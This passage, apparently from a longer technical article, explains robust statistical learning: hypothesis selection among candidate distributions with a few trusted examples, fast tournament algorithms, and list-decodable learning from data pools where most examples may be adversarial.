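A method is *proper* if its answer must be one of the candidates. No proper method can guarantee a factor below 3 unless the number of trusted examples grows with the number of possible outcomes. Bousquet and colleagues stated this result in 2019, but their proof contained an error, which Aamand and colleagues found and fixed.

The repaired construction uses a true distribution that is hard to distinguish from a uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability. The construction divides a huge set of outcomes into four equal parts. Candidate a gives each outcome in part 1 a probability 1% above the uniform value and each outcome in part 2 a probability 1% below it, and matches the uniform distribution elsewhere. Candidate b does the same with parts 3 and 4.

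To get p\* from a, we divide parts 1 and 2 into blocks of 101 outcomes and pick one outcome at random in each block. We change only the probabilities of the picked outcomes, to zero in part 1 and to twice the uniform value in part 2. Since 100 × 1.01 = 101 and 100 × 0.99 + 2 = 101, every block has the same total probability as under the uniform distribution.

A single trusted example from a block doesn't help detect the alteration, because the picked outcome could be anywhere in the block. The learner would need at least two examples from the same block, and with enough blocks this almost never happens. The trusted set therefore looks like a sample from the uniform distribution. It would look the same if p\* were an altered copy of b, so the learner can only guess.

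A wrong guess nearly triples the distance to p\*. Consider one block from each part, with distances in units of the uniform probability of one outcome. p\* is 1.01 units from a because of the picked outcomes. It is 3.01 units from b: 1 for the picked outcomes, 1 for the small differences in parts 1 and 2 that b lacks, and 1.01 for those in parts 3 and 4 that p\* lacks. The ratio is about 2.98, and longer blocks with smaller differences bring it arbitrarily close to 3. In a list of m candidates of this kind, a proper method finds the best one with probability only about 1/m.

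### Factor 2 with answers off the list

In the same example, the uniform distribution is only 2 units from p\*. The learner could output it without knowing whether a or b was the better candidate, and would achieve a factor of about 2. But the uniform distribution is not on the list, so only an *improper* method can choose it.

Bousquet and colleagues show that an improper method can achieve a factor of 2 for any finite list. They look for a distribution q whose distance from each candidate exceeds that of p\* by at most ε. Such a q exists because p\* itself meets this condition. If the best candidate a is at distance r from p\*, then q is within r + ε of a, and so within 2r + ε of p\*.

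The distance from p\* to each candidate is unknown, so one of their algorithms keeps a lower bound on each distance, starting at zero. If some distribution is within ε of meeting all the bounds, the algorithm outputs it. Otherwise, the minimax theorem from game theory gives a set of measurements to make on the trusted examples, at least one of which must show that a bound is too low. The algorithm raises that bound by ε/2 and tries again. No distance exceeds 1, so the algorithm stops after at most 2m/ε rounds.

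Mahalanabis and Štefankovič had earlier found a simpler answer for two candidates. The learner mixes a and b so that the mixture's probability for their Scheffé set equals the trusted share. In the hospital example, the weights are about 0.956 on a and 0.044 on b, and the mixture is about 0.018 from p\*, slightly closer than a. In general, the mixture's distance from a equals the difference between a's probability for the set and the trusted share. This difference is at most r + η, so the mixture is within 2r + η of p\*.

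Mixtures lose most of this advantage on longer lists. Aamand and colleagues proved that the best factor a mixture of m candidates can guarantee is 3 − 2/m, which is 2 for two candidates but 2.8 for ten and 2.9 for twenty. To reach 2 on a longer list, the learner must output a distribution that is not a mixture of the candidates. No method can guarantee a factor below 2 unless the number of examples it uses depends on the number of outcomes.

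Achieving factor 2 used to require more trusted data as well. The number of examples that the 2019 algorithms needed either grew at least as fast as the square root of m or depended on the number of outcomes. In 2021, Bousquet, Moran and three other researchers reduced this to order log m/ε² for a fixed probability of failure, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Kale and colleagues removed those factors in 2026 with a method that needs order log(m/δ)/ε² examples, the same as for factor 3. At each outcome, their method takes weighted quantiles of the probabilities that the candidates assign, averages them over many rounds and rescales the result to sum to 1. The output is a long list of weights rather than a recognisable distribution, so a learner who wants a simple answer, such as a single Gaussian, may still prefer to choose one of the candidates and accept factor 3.

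## How fast can the choice be made, and can the winner be certified?

A few thousand trusted examples are enough to choose among a million distributions, but the computation may take weeks. Both the round-robin tournament and the faster version of the minimum distance estimate examine the Scheffé set of every pair of candidates. There are about m²/2 pairs, or 500 billion for a million candidates. For each pair, the learner checks whether each trusted example falls in the Scheffé set. With the 3,823 examples required for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that makes about 1.9 quadrillion checks, which would take about three weeks at a billion checks per second. With ten million candidates, it would take more than six years.

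Algorithms such as SIFT build lists of only about 1/α candidates from an untrusted pool, so comparing all pairs takes little compute. Lists are long when a learner covers a whole family of distributions with a fine grid. Aliakbarpour, Bun and Smith (2024), in *Optimal Hypothesis Selection in (Almost) Linear Time*, give mixtures of Gaussians as an example. A grid that comes within γ of every mixture of j Gaussians needs on the order of γ^(−3j) candidates, which is a million for two Gaussians and γ = 0.1. Running a semi-verified learner on random groups of pool examples also produces long lists. For groups of six and α = 0.1, the list has about a million candidates.

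### Tournaments with fewer tests

If the Scheffé test always picked the better candidate, the learner could find the best one in m − 1 tests by comparing two candidates, keeping the winner, comparing it with the next candidate, and so on. But even without sampling error, the test reliably picks the better candidate only when the other is more than three times as far from p\*. Acharya and colleagues showed that this procedure can therefore drift from each winner to a slightly worse one, so no fixed approximation factor holds for long lists.

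In a *knockout tournament*, the learner pairs the candidates at random, keeps the winner of each pair and repeats until one is left. This also takes m − 1 tests, because each test removes one candidate. But in any round, the best remaining candidate may lose to one that is three times as far from p\*, and the same can happen in the next round. A million candidates need 20 rounds, so the guarantee allows a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which is too large to be useful. Acharya and colleagues could not determine the exact factor. Their simulations suggest that a knockout can end four such steps below the best candidate, a factor of 3⁴ = 81.

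They repaired the knockout by setting aside a random sample of the remaining candidates before each round, then holding a round-robin among the saved candidates and the last survivors. If many candidates are within 3r of p\*, where r is the best candidate's distance, the sample probably includes one of them. If few are, the best candidate is probably never paired with one and survives the knockout. Either way, a candidate within 3r probably reaches the round-robin, which can multiply the distance by another 9, for a total factor of 27.

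Their *quick-select* method achieves a factor of 9. The learner picks a random candidate as the pivot, tests it against all the others and keeps only those that beat it. It repeats this with a new pivot from those left until only one candidate remains or none beats the pivot. On average, a random pivot loses to at most half of the others, so the expected number of tests is below 2m. For a million candidates, that is about 250,000 times fewer tests than comparing every pair.

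The factor of 9 comes from using the test twice. The best candidate, a, drops out in a comparison only if it loses to a pivot, which must then be within about 3r of p\*. Every candidate that stays in has beaten the same pivot, so it is within about 9r of p\*. If a is itself the pivot, the candidates that beat it are within about 3r of p\*.

Aamand, Andoni and colleagues (2023), in *Data Structures for Density Estimation*, reduced the time for a constant-factor guarantee from order m·log m/ε² to order m/ε². This is less time than one full test per candidate would take, so most comparisons can use only part of the trusted set. Their algorithm matched the earlier one's accuracy with less than half as many comparisons on synthetic data, and with as few as a fifth as many on network data.

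### Factor 3 without all the pairs

The minimum distance estimate scores a candidate by its largest gap from the trusted share over its Scheffé sets with all its rivals. The proof of factor 3 needs only the gap against the best candidate, a. If that gap is at most r, the candidate is within 3r of p\*. The learner doesn't know which candidate is a, so it measures all the gaps. A random sample of rivals would probably leave a out.

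Aliakbarpour and colleagues published an algorithm in 2024 that avoids this problem. It gives every candidate a provisional score, which starts at zero and equals the largest gap measured so far. Starting with the group of candidates that have the lowest scores, it searches the whole list for a *prompting* candidate, one whose comparisons would raise the scores of a large share of the group. It tests for this on a few random members of the group. When it finds a prompting candidate, it compares that candidate with the entire group, and the members whose scores rise move to higher groups. If the group empties, the algorithm moves on to the next one.

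If the search fails, the algorithm outputs a random member of the group. To see why this works, suppose the scores in the group lie between b and b + ε. The search included a and found that it was not prompting, so most members have a gap against a of at most about b + ε. All the lower groups are empty, so a's provisional score is at least b. Since none of a's gaps can exceed r, r is also at least b. Most members therefore have a gap against a of at most about r + ε, which is what factor 3 requires.

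Only most of the group is guaranteed to be good, so a member picked from it may be bad. To keep the chance of that below δ, the search has to detect a candidate that would raise the scores of even a share δ of the group. That takes at least 1/δ tests per candidate, and a successful search may remove only a share δ of the group. The total time is of order m/(δ³ε³), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 10¹⁵, compared with 10¹⁴ for comparing all pairs, which takes time of order m²/ε². The near-linear algorithm is therefore faster than comparing all pairs only when the learner accepts a fairly high risk of failure. The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm whose time depends only logarithmically on δ, but its factor is 4.

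In *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (2025), Aamand and colleagues reduced the time to order m/(δε²), which is 10¹⁰ in the same example. Their algorithm sets a threshold b instead of moving up through the groups. It either shows that every candidate has some gap above b, which proves that r is at least b, or returns a candidate whose gap against a is probably no larger than b. A binary search then finds two thresholds ε apart that give different results, and the candidate returned at the higher one is within 3r + ε of p\*. The algorithm still removes a share δ of the candidates at a time, which takes about (log m)/δ rounds, so Aamand and colleagues expected any further gain to need a new technique.

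They left open whether an algorithm can achieve factor 3 in near-linear time that grows only with log(1/δ), and whether one with a factor below 3 can run in a time that doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. Both questions were answered yes in autumn 2026.

Zou (2026) answered the question about factor 3 in *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians*. The algorithm starts by giving every candidate equal weight. For any outcome, it can compute the weighted median of the probabilities that the candidates assign to that outcome. In each round, it draws one trusted example and one artificial example from a mixture of the candidates. A candidate gains weight if it gives the trusted example more probability than the median does, or the artificial example less. The algorithm outputs the candidate with the smallest estimated average distance to the medians from all the rounds.

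This works because the updates keep the medians, on average, almost as close to each candidate as p\* is. Since p\* is within r of a, the medians are within about r of a, and so within about 2r of p\*. The chosen candidate is about as close to the medians as a is, or closer, so it is within about r of them and within about 3r of p\*.

Kale and colleagues answered the question about lower factors with a factor-2 method that averages weighted quantiles. The running time of the 2021 factor-2 algorithm grew with the number of outcomes, so it would never finish on real-valued data. Kale and colleagues' method takes on the order of (m/ε² + 1/ε⁴)·log(m/δ) steps on average, up to a further logarithmic factor. For lists longer than about 1/ε² candidates, this is little more than the time for factor 3. The method also never needs the numerical value of a probability, only which of two candidates gives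 an outcome a higher probability. Aamand, Zou and four co-authors independently achieved the same factor with the same number of trusted examples.

| Algorithm | Main idea | Factor | Time (order) | Dependence on δ | Trusted examples (order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues, 2024 | Raise the lowest scores with prompting candidates | 3 | m/(δ³ε³)* | 1/δ³ | log(m/δ)/ε² |
| Aamand and colleagues, 2025 | Binary search for a threshold | 3 | m/(δε²)* | 1/δ | log(m/δ)/ε² |
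| Zou, 2026 | Choose the candidate nearest to weighted medians | 3 | m·log(m/δ)/ε² | log(1/δ) | log(m/δ)/ε² |
| Kale and colleagues, 2026 | Average weighted quantiles | 2 | (m/ε² + 1/ε⁴)·log(m/δ)* | log(1/δ) | log(m/δ)/ε² |

\* Apart from further logarithmic factors.

The last column omits constants that matter when trusted examples are scarce. Zou's proof uses about 400·ln(3m/δ)/ε² rounds with one trusted example each. For a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 800,000 trusted examples, compared with 3,823 for the method that examines all pairs. At a billion lookups per second, looking up the candidates' probabilities would take about half an hour with Zou's method and three weeks with the all-pairs method. The constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, so fewer examples may be enough in practice. But a learner who wants the proven guarantee and has only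 4,000 trusted examples still has to use the all-pairs method.

### Why repetition does not buy confidence

It may be surprising that a small δ was ever hard to achieve, because for most learning problems the learner can run the algorithm several times, check the answers and keep the best. If an algorithm fails one time in three, five independent runs all fail less than one time in 200, so at least one of the five answers is almost certainly good.

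When the answers are distributions, choosing the best of five is another hypothesis selection problem. The best one is within 3r of p\*, but selecting among the five can triple that distance, so the combined factor is 9. Aliakbarpour and colleagues knew of no general way to increase the confidence without increasing the factor. Zou's algorithm avoids the problem by making a single long run that doesn't require measuring how far any candidate is from p\*.

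Higher confidence can also require more trusted examples. *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (Aliakbarpour, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the 2024 algorithm to sensitive data. This version limits how much its output can reveal about any one example, which would suit a trusted set of medical records. It keeps the approximation factor of 3, but the number of examples it needs grows as 1/δ², so reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes at least 100 times as many.

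### A winner of unknown quality

The underlying obstacle is that a small sample can't measure total variation distance. Suppose there are 37 yes-or-no questions, which have 137 billion possible response patterns, and the only candidate on the list is the uniform distribution over those patterns. The candidate's distance from p\* is 0 if p\* is also uniform, but 1/2 if p\* is uniform over a randomly chosen half of the patterns.

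Only repeated patterns can show whether p\* covers all the patterns or half of them, because repeats are twice as likely if it covers half. But the chance of even one repeat among 3,823 trusted examples is about 1 in 19,000 if p\* covers all the patterns and 1 in 9,400 if it covers half. Aamand and colleagues cite the general result that detecting such a difference takes a number of examples proportional to the square root of the number of outcomes. That square root is about 370,000 here. Estimating the distance itself can take nearly as many examples as there are outcomes.

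This list has only one member, so choosing the best is trivial, but the learner still can't tell whether that member is perfect or badly wrong. Longer lists have the same problem, because the guarantee 3r + ε bounds the winner's error in terms of r, which the learner can't estimate either. The algorithms of 2026 make it almost certain that the winner is nearly the best on the list, but they don't show that any member of the list is good.

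The trusted examples can, however, prove a candidate bad. A candidate's distance from p\* is at least its error on any single event. In the hospital example, candidate b missed the trusted share by 0.43, so it must be at least about 0.43 from p\*. If even the lowest score on the list is 0.3, r must be about 0.3 or more, and the learner should look for a better list. A low score does not certify a candidate, because the candidate may be wrong about events that nobody checked.

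Any assurance that the winner is good must therefore come from elsewhere. When a grid covers a family of distributions to within γ, r is at most γ if p\* belongs to the family. In semi-verified learning, the assurance comes from the theorem used to build the list, which assumes that a share α of the pool comes from p\*. If the true share is smaller, the list may contain no good candidate, but the selection method will still return a winner.

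With predictors, the learner can certify the winner. About 1,060 fresh trusted examples are enough to estimate a chosen rule's error rate to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, however many outcomes are possible. Repetition also works here, because the learner can measure the rules from several runs and keep the best. This adds a small amount to the error rather than multiplying it by a larger factor.

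The same approach helps a learner who needs a distribution only to answer particular questions. If the learner fixes 1,000 yes-or-no questions in advance, such as whether a child went to hospital last year, about 2,440 trusted examples are enough to check all the distribution's answers to within 5 percentage points, again with 99% confidence.

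## When is a single trusted example enough?

A short list of candidate means exists because honest examples gather around their mean, so each one is a rough estimate of it. By contrast, one caregiver's record is consistent with a vast number of rules for predicting hospital visits. The general algorithm of Charikar and colleagues also covers such prediction problems. It narrows the possible answers to a small ellipse instead of a finite list, and for some problems one trusted example is then enough to pick a good answer.

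### Losses in place of means

An answer is now a vector w of d numbers, such as the weights a prediction rule gives to d survey items. Each example i has a loss function f_i(w), which is low when w fits that example well. To estimate a mean, the learner can use f_i(w) = ½‖w − x_i‖². In *logistic regression*, which predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from a vector of features x, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y⟨w, x⟩)).

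The learner must find a vector w with a low average loss f̄(w) over the target distribution p\*. The error of w is its excess loss over the best possible choice w\*, f̄(w) − f̄(w\*). All candidate vectors lie within a distance r of the origin. The losses must be convex, meaning that their graphs never curve downwards, but otherwise the adversary can give the false examples any losses.

### How much the honest examples vary

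The gradient of f_i at w is a vector that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Honest examples have different gradients, and the guarantees depend on a quantity S that measures the variation:

S² = the maximum, over every w and every direction u of length 1, of the honest examples' average of ⟨∇f_i(w) − ∇f̄(w), u⟩².

So S is roughly the standard deviation of the honest gradients in the direction where they vary most. When the task is to estimate a mean, the gradients vary exactly as the examples do. If the examples have variance 1 in every direction and the honest examples far outnumber the dimensions, S is close to 1. It doesn't grow with the dimension d, even though an example's typical distance from the mean grows as √d.

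A small S also means that the average gradient over any large subset of the honest examples is close to the true average. For a subset containing a fraction β of them, the distance is at most S/√β, or about 1.4·S for half of them. Ordinary learning theory requires only the average over the whole honest sample to be accurate, which is a weaker condition.

Charikar and colleagues show that S stays within a constant factor of the gradients' standard deviation if their tails are as thin as a Gaussian's and there are at least about d honest examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With heavier tails, a few extreme honest examples can make S large. Bounded variance is still enough for estimating means, because given at least d honest examples, there is very probably a subset of at least half of them for which S is at most 4.9 standard deviations. We can treat that subset as the honest data and the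 rest as false, which at worst halves α. The adversary can't affect S, because S depends only on the honest data.

### The algorithm step by step

The usual approach would be to find the single w with the lowest total loss, but one false example with an enormous loss could move that w anywhere. The algorithm instead gives every example its own vector w_i and keeps all the vectors inside one ellipse centred on the origin. A matrix Y describes the ellipse, and its trace, tr(Y), is the sum of the squared lengths of the half-axes. Charikar and colleagues give these steps:

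1. Give every example a weight c_i of 1.
2. Find the vectors and the ellipse that minimise Σ c_i·f_i(w_i) + λ·tr(Y), with every w_i inside the ellipse. The penalty λ is √(8α)·nS/r, so the learner needs values for α, S and r.
3. If tr(Y) is at most 6r²/α, stop and return the ellipse.
4. Otherwise, find for each example the average of the vectors that gives it the lowest loss. No single vector may make up more than 2/(αn) of the average. Let z_i be the amount by which this loss exceeds the example's loss at its own vector w_i.
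5. Multiply each weight by 1 − z_i/z_max, where z_max is the largest z_i among examples that still have weight, and go back to step 2.

The limit in step 4 forces each average to include at least αn/2 vectors. In a pool of 10,000 with α = 0.1, that is 500 vectors. An honest example is one of 1,000 drawn from the same distribution, so some average of 500 vectors should fit it fairly well. Step 5 completely removes at least one example in each round, so the algorithm eventually stops.

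The minimisation in step 2 is convex, and a computer can solve it in time polynomial in n and d, but that can still be far too long. In a million dimensions, Y alone has about 500 billion distinct entries, and *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* describes the running time as prohibitive for high-dimensional problems. The SIFT algorithm in that paper is much faster, but it only estimates means.

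### Why stretching the ellipse exposes false examples

The examples share nothing except the ellipse, so an adversary can affect the honest vectors only by changing its shape. Suppose one false example has the loss 10¹⁰⁰·‖w − v‖² for some distant vector v. Any distance from v adds so much loss that the ellipse stretches to reach v. But an average of 500 vectors will be far from v if only one of them is at v. The example's z_i is therefore enormous, and step 5 removes the example's weight.

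The adversary could instead give 500 false examples the same target v. Their vectors would then average to v, so their z_i would be close to zero and the examples would keep their weight. However, a pool of 10,000 has room for only 20 such groups. No vector is longer than r, so each group needs to add at most r² to the ellipse's trace. The total is at most 20r², which is within the algorithm's limit of 60r².

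The proof extends this to every strategy. If the learner replaced each vector with the best average from step 4, all the new vectors would fit in an ellipse with a trace of at most 2r²/α. Since the original solution has the lowest possible total of loss and penalty, the loss it saves must be at least as large as the extra penalty it incurs:

Σ c_i·z_i ≥ λ·(tr(Y) − 2r²/α).

The ellipse can therefore be large only if the sum of the z_i is large. The honest examples can't contribute much to that sum. The weighted average of all the honest vectors is one of the averages allowed in step 4, and if the honest examples have similar gradients, it suits them almost as well as their own vectors do. So they contribute at most αnS·(√tr(Y) + r), which grows only with the square root of the trace. Once the trace exceeds 6r²/α, they contribute at most a fraction α/2 of the sum.

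Step 5 removes weight from each example in proportion to c_i·z_i, so at most a fraction α/2 of the removed weight comes from honest examples. The whole pool starts with weight n, so the honest examples lose at most αn/2, which is half their original weight. In the pool of 10,000, they keep at least 500 of their original 1,000 units of weight.

### What the ellipse guarantees

When the algorithm stops, the trace is at most 6r²/α, and the ellipse contains a vector w with

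f̄(w) − f̄(w\*) ≤ 18·S·r/√α.

This w is the weighted average of the honest vectors. The learner can't calculate it without knowing which examples are honest, but it must lie in the ellipse because all the honest vectors do.

Three terms contribute to this bound. Extending the ellipse to include w\* would add at most r² to the trace, so the honest examples' total loss at their own vectors is at most λr² above their total loss at w\*. Replacing those vectors with their average adds at most αnS·(√tr(Y) + r). Going from the honest sample to the whole distribution p\* adds at most 2αnSr. The sum is at most 9√α·nSr, and dividing it by the remaining honest weight, which is at least αn/2, gives the bound.

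Without the pool, the learner can only place w\* in a ball of radius r, which has trace d·r². With α = 0.1 and a million dimensions, the pool reduces the trace from 1,000,000r² to at most 60r². At most 60 of the ellipse's half-axes can then be as long as r, and the root-mean-square length of all the half-axes is below 1% of r. In fewer than 60 dimensions, the theorem doesn't guarantee an ellipse with a smaller trace than the ball's.

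When the learner is estimating a mean, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so most of the honest vectors are close to w\*. Charikar and colleagues then cluster the vectors and rerun the algorithm on each cluster with a smaller r. Repeating this produces a finite list of candidates whose error no longer depends on the original r. A loss that is flat in most directions doesn't produce such clusters, so the learner has to choose from the ellipse itself.

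### Choosing from the ellipse

One trusted example is enough to make this choice if the loss has the form φ(⟨w, x⟩), where φ never changes faster than its input. Logistic regression qualifies if x is replaced with yx, the features multiplied by the label. The learner picks ŵ, the vector in the ellipse with the lowest loss on the trusted example.

One example's loss can be very different from the average loss, but restricting w to the ellipse limits the typical gap. Take the linear loss −⟨w, x⟩, where x has mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. The gap between the trusted example's loss and the average loss is |⟨w, x − μ⟩|. If w can be anywhere in the ball, the largest gap is r times the length of x − μ, which is about r√d in d dimensions, or 1,000r in a million dimensions. If w must lie in the ellipse, the expected square of the largest gap is at most tr(Y). For α = 0.1, the typical gap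 is then at most about 7.7r in any dimension.

If the gap is at most Δ everywhere in the ellipse, then ŵ is at most 2Δ worse than the best vector there. The general result is that, with probability at least 1 − t^(−q),

f̄(ŵ) − f̄(w\*) < C·(S + t·σ_q)·r/√α.

Here C is a constant, and the learner can choose any t to trade accuracy against confidence. σ_q bounds the spread of x in every direction, based on the qth power of its deviations from the mean. With q = 2 it bounds the standard deviation, and a larger q requires thinner tails.

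The failure probability, t^(−q), is the chance that the one trusted example is unusual. Reducing it to 1% requires t = 10 if q = 2, but only about 3.2 if q = 4 and 1.8 if q = 8. Rerunning the algorithm with the same trusted example doesn't reduce it. Using more trusted examples helps up to a point. With a linear loss, averaging k of them divides the typical gap by √k but doesn't reduce the S term, which comes from the pool.

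As with a finite list, the adversary must not know the trusted example. Otherwise, the adversary could give 500 false examples the same target in the direction of x − μ and bring the largest gap back to about r√d.

The linear loss also provides a numerical example. Minimising it with r = 1 means finding the direction of the mean, and a direction w scores ⟨w, μ⟩. Suppose that μ has length 500, d is a million, α is 0.1 and S is about 1. The best possible score is 500. Some vector in the ellipse scores at least 443, and choosing with one trusted example lowers the score by at most about 15 on average, so the chosen vector scores at least about 428 on average. The direction of the trusted example alone would score about 224.

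However, the average of 11 trusted examples would also score about 428, so using the pool saves only ten trusted examples. This saving grows in proportion to d with everything else fixed. The constant of 18 may also be larger than necessary. For this question, a list of candidate means would work much better, because the mean determines its direction. The ellipse is more useful for losses that don't reduce to a mean.

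Charikar and colleagues also prove a result for estimating a distribution from an *exponential family* with one trusted example. In such a family, the probability of x is proportional to e^⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is now a fixed list of measurements of x and the learner has to find θ. Gaussians with a known variance are one such family. Besides the projection ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, the negative log-likelihood has a second term, which adds no noise because it is the same for every example. With one trusted example, the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the best distribution in the family is of order σr/√α, where σ² bounds the variance of the measurements in every direction.

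With random pool examples in place of the trusted one, the conversion described earlier turns this result into a list of order ln(1/δ)/α answers.

### When the guarantee is empty

The bound on excess loss can be too large to be informative. Charikar and colleagues give an example from linear classification. The features x are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and the label y is the sign of ⟨u, x⟩ for an unknown direction u. The learner uses the logistic loss.

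Guessing w = 0 gives both labels a probability of one half and a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every example. No loss is below zero, so this guess has an excess loss of at most 0.69, and it requires no data. With α = 0.1 and S = r = 1, the theorem's bound is weaker. It guarantees only that the ellipse contains a vector with an excess loss of at most 57. Even without the factor of 18, the bound would be 3.2.

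A smaller r doesn't help. At w = 0, the gradient for each example is −yx/2. The average gradient has length 0.4, so moving a distance r from zero can reduce the average loss by at most 0.4r. But the gradients have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction perpendicular to u, so S is at least about 0.5. Even without the factor of 18, the bound is at least about 0.5r/√α, which is more than 0.4r for every r and every α.

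The same calculation gives a test for any convex loss. The theorem can guarantee an improvement on w = 0 only if the average honest gradient at zero is longer than 18·S/√α, which is about 57 for α = 0.1 and S = 1. Finding the direction of a mean passes this test, because its average gradient has length 500. In the classification example, the average gradient is shorter than S, so the test fails.

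Another method might learn a useful classifier from the pool even when the bound is empty. Charikar and colleagues cite earlier proofs that learning a linear rule of this kind is computationally intractable in general for any α below 1. They also cite algorithms with strong guarantees for well-behaved features, such as Gaussian ones, but those guarantees don't extend to pools where at least half the examples are false.

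## How small can the honest share of the data be?

The guarantees so far weaken as the honest fraction α falls, but they don't show when the pool becomes worthless. For yes-or-no questions, Meister and Valiant found the exact point, which depends on how many questions each person answers. If each honest person answers ten questions without error, the pool remains useful as long as more than one person in 1,024 is honest.

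### The model and the threshold

There are N items, each with a true value of yes or no, such as whether students like a certain product. Each of n reviewers rates r randomly chosen items (r is no longer a distance). A fraction α of the reviewers is honest, and each of their ratings is wrong independently with probability p < 1/2. The other reviewers can answer however they like. The trusted set consists of the true values of k randomly chosen items. The learner must give a value for every item and, with probability at least 1 − δ, get at most εN wrong.

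With enough reviewers, a learner can do this whenever

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

The condition is equivalent to α(1 − p)^r > 1/2^r. The left side is the probability that a random reviewer is honest and rates all r items correctly. The right side is the share each of the 2^r possible answer patterns would have if all were equally common.

| Error rate p of honest reviewers | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
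| 0 | 50% | 6.25% | 0.098% (1/1,024) |
| 0.1 | 56% | 9.5% | 0.28% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 20% | 1.7% |

If each reviewer gives one rating and honest reviewers make no errors, honest reviewers must be in the majority. Each additional rating per reviewer halves the required share. The share falls much more slowly when honest reviewers make errors, and at p = 1/2 their ratings would be coin flips, so no number of them would help.

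### Why the pool is worthless at the threshold

Suppose α equals 1/(2 − 2p)^r, and take any group of r items. An honest reviewer produces a particular pattern with j errors with probability p^j·(1 − p)^(r−j). Because p is below 1/2, this is largest for the correct pattern, where j = 0. Honest reviewers who produce the correct pattern therefore make up α(1 − p)^r = 1/2^r of all reviewers, and those who produce any other particular pattern make up a smaller share (none if p = 0).

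The dishonest reviewers can now add ratings to each of the other patterns until it also has a share of 1/2^r. These additions total 1 − α, the share of ratings they control. Every pattern is then equally common for every group of items, as if all the reviewers had flipped coins. This happens whatever the true values are, so the pool contains no information about them and the learner has only the k trusted values. If α is below the threshold, the honest reviewers contribute even less to the correct pattern, and the same strategy works.

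Suppose r = 2, p = 0 and α = 1/4, and students like both of two products. The honest quarter of reviewers answers yes to both. Under the strategy, the other three quarters split equally among the three remaining patterns of answers.

### What the ratings rule out

Above the threshold, the dishonest reviewers no longer have enough ratings to hide the truth completely. Suppose α is 0.3, p is 0, and students like both product A and product B. The dishonest 70% can form two more groups as large as the honest one, so that 30% of reviewers like both products, 30% like only B and 30% like neither. That leaves 10% for the fourth pattern, liking only A.

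In general, the correct pattern for any group of r items has a share above 1/2^r if enough reviewers have rated that group. The shares of all 2^r patterns add up to 1, so they can't all be above 1/2^r. The learner rules out every pattern with a share of 1/2^r or less. This removes at least one pattern for every group but never the correct one.

This turns the ratings into a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which means finding values for many variables that satisfy rules about small groups of them. More than one solution may satisfy all the rules. For example, if every pair of items must be either "both yes" or "both no", then all yes and all no both work, and a trusted rating of one item is enough to choose between them.

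A few trusted items are also not always enough to find a perfect answer. If the only pattern ruled out for each group of r items is "all no", then any assignment with at most r − 1 noes is possible, and the learner would have to check nearly every item to find the noes. The guarantee therefore allows a small share ε of errors.

### The algorithm for pairs

Suppose r = 2 and the ratings have ruled out one pattern for each pair among four products, A, B, C and D. The learner doesn't know that students like A and B but not C or D.

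| Pair | Pattern ruled out | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A yes, B no | If A is yes, B is yes. If B is no, A is no. |
| A, C | A yes, C yes | If A is yes, C is no. If C is yes, A is no. |
| A, D | A no, D yes | If A is no, D is no. If D is yes, A is yes. |
| B, C | B no, C no | If B is no, C is yes. If C is no, B is yes. |
| B, D | B no, D yes | If B is no, D is no. If D is yes, B is yes. |
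| C, D | C yes, D no | If C is yes, D is yes. If D is no, C is no. |

Each ruled-out pattern means that one value of the first item fixes the second, and one value of the second fixes the first. So at least one of each item's two values fixes at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call this value *optimistic*, because the learner would make a lot of progress if it were true, and they call the opposite value *pessimistic*. For A, yes fixes B and C while no fixes only D, so yes is optimistic. The optimistic value is no for B and yes for C and D.

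The learner guesses that every item has its pessimistic value, which here means no for A, yes for B, and no for C and D. It then compares these guesses with the trusted values of randomly chosen items. There are two possible results:

- **All the checks agree.** The learner accepts the pessimistic values. As in the test that discards a rule at its first mistake, ln(1/δ)/ε random checks are enough to detect an error rate above ε. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 93 checks.
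- **A check fails.** The learner has found an item whose true value is optimistic. If the trusted value of A is yes, then B must be yes and C must be no. These conclusions are certain, because the ratings never rule out the true pattern.

In the example, three of the four guesses are right, and a check of A reveals the one mistake. D remains open because both of its values fit everything the learner now knows. On a long list, the learner would repeat the procedure on the open items. Each failed check settles at least half of the open items, so with ε = 0.05, about six rounds leave less than 2.5% of all items open, and the learner can fill those in arbitrarily.

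Later rounds have fewer open items, so fewer of the random trusted items fall among them. But mistakes in those rounds also matter less. If only 100 of 1,000 items are open, getting 10% of them wrong adds 1 percentage point to the overall error. Meister and Valiant therefore require less accuracy as the list of open items shrinks, which keeps the number of trusted items needed roughly proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

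### From larger groups to smaller ones

For r = 3, the ratings rule out a pattern for each group of three items but don't directly rule out any for pairs. The learner can create rules for pairs by extending the pessimistic guess. If the ruled-out pattern for a pair and a third item is "yes, no, yes", then "yes, no" on the pair forces the third item to be no. So for every third item, at least one of the pair's four patterns fixes that item's value, and one of the four must therefore fix at least a quarter of the other items. This pattern is called optimistic, and the learner assumes it is false.

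Every pair now has a ruled-out pattern, so the algorithm for pairs can begin. In general, the learner moves from groups of r items to groups of r − 1, continuing until each single item has one guessed value. At each step, some pattern on a group of r − 1 items determines the values of at least a 1/2^(r−1) fraction of the other items.

However, the rules for smaller groups are guesses, and some may be false. If a check finds that item A has its optimistic value, the learner works out what this implies through the rules for pairs and checks some of those implications too. If they hold, it accepts them. If one fails, say for item B, then A and B together have a pattern that the learner had wrongly assumed they didn't have. It can then use the rules for groups of three, and so on. The rules for groups of r come directly from the ratings, so the learner never needs to go beyond groups of that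 size. Each round settles a fixed share of the open items, whatever the value of N.

### Fewer trusted items or less computing time

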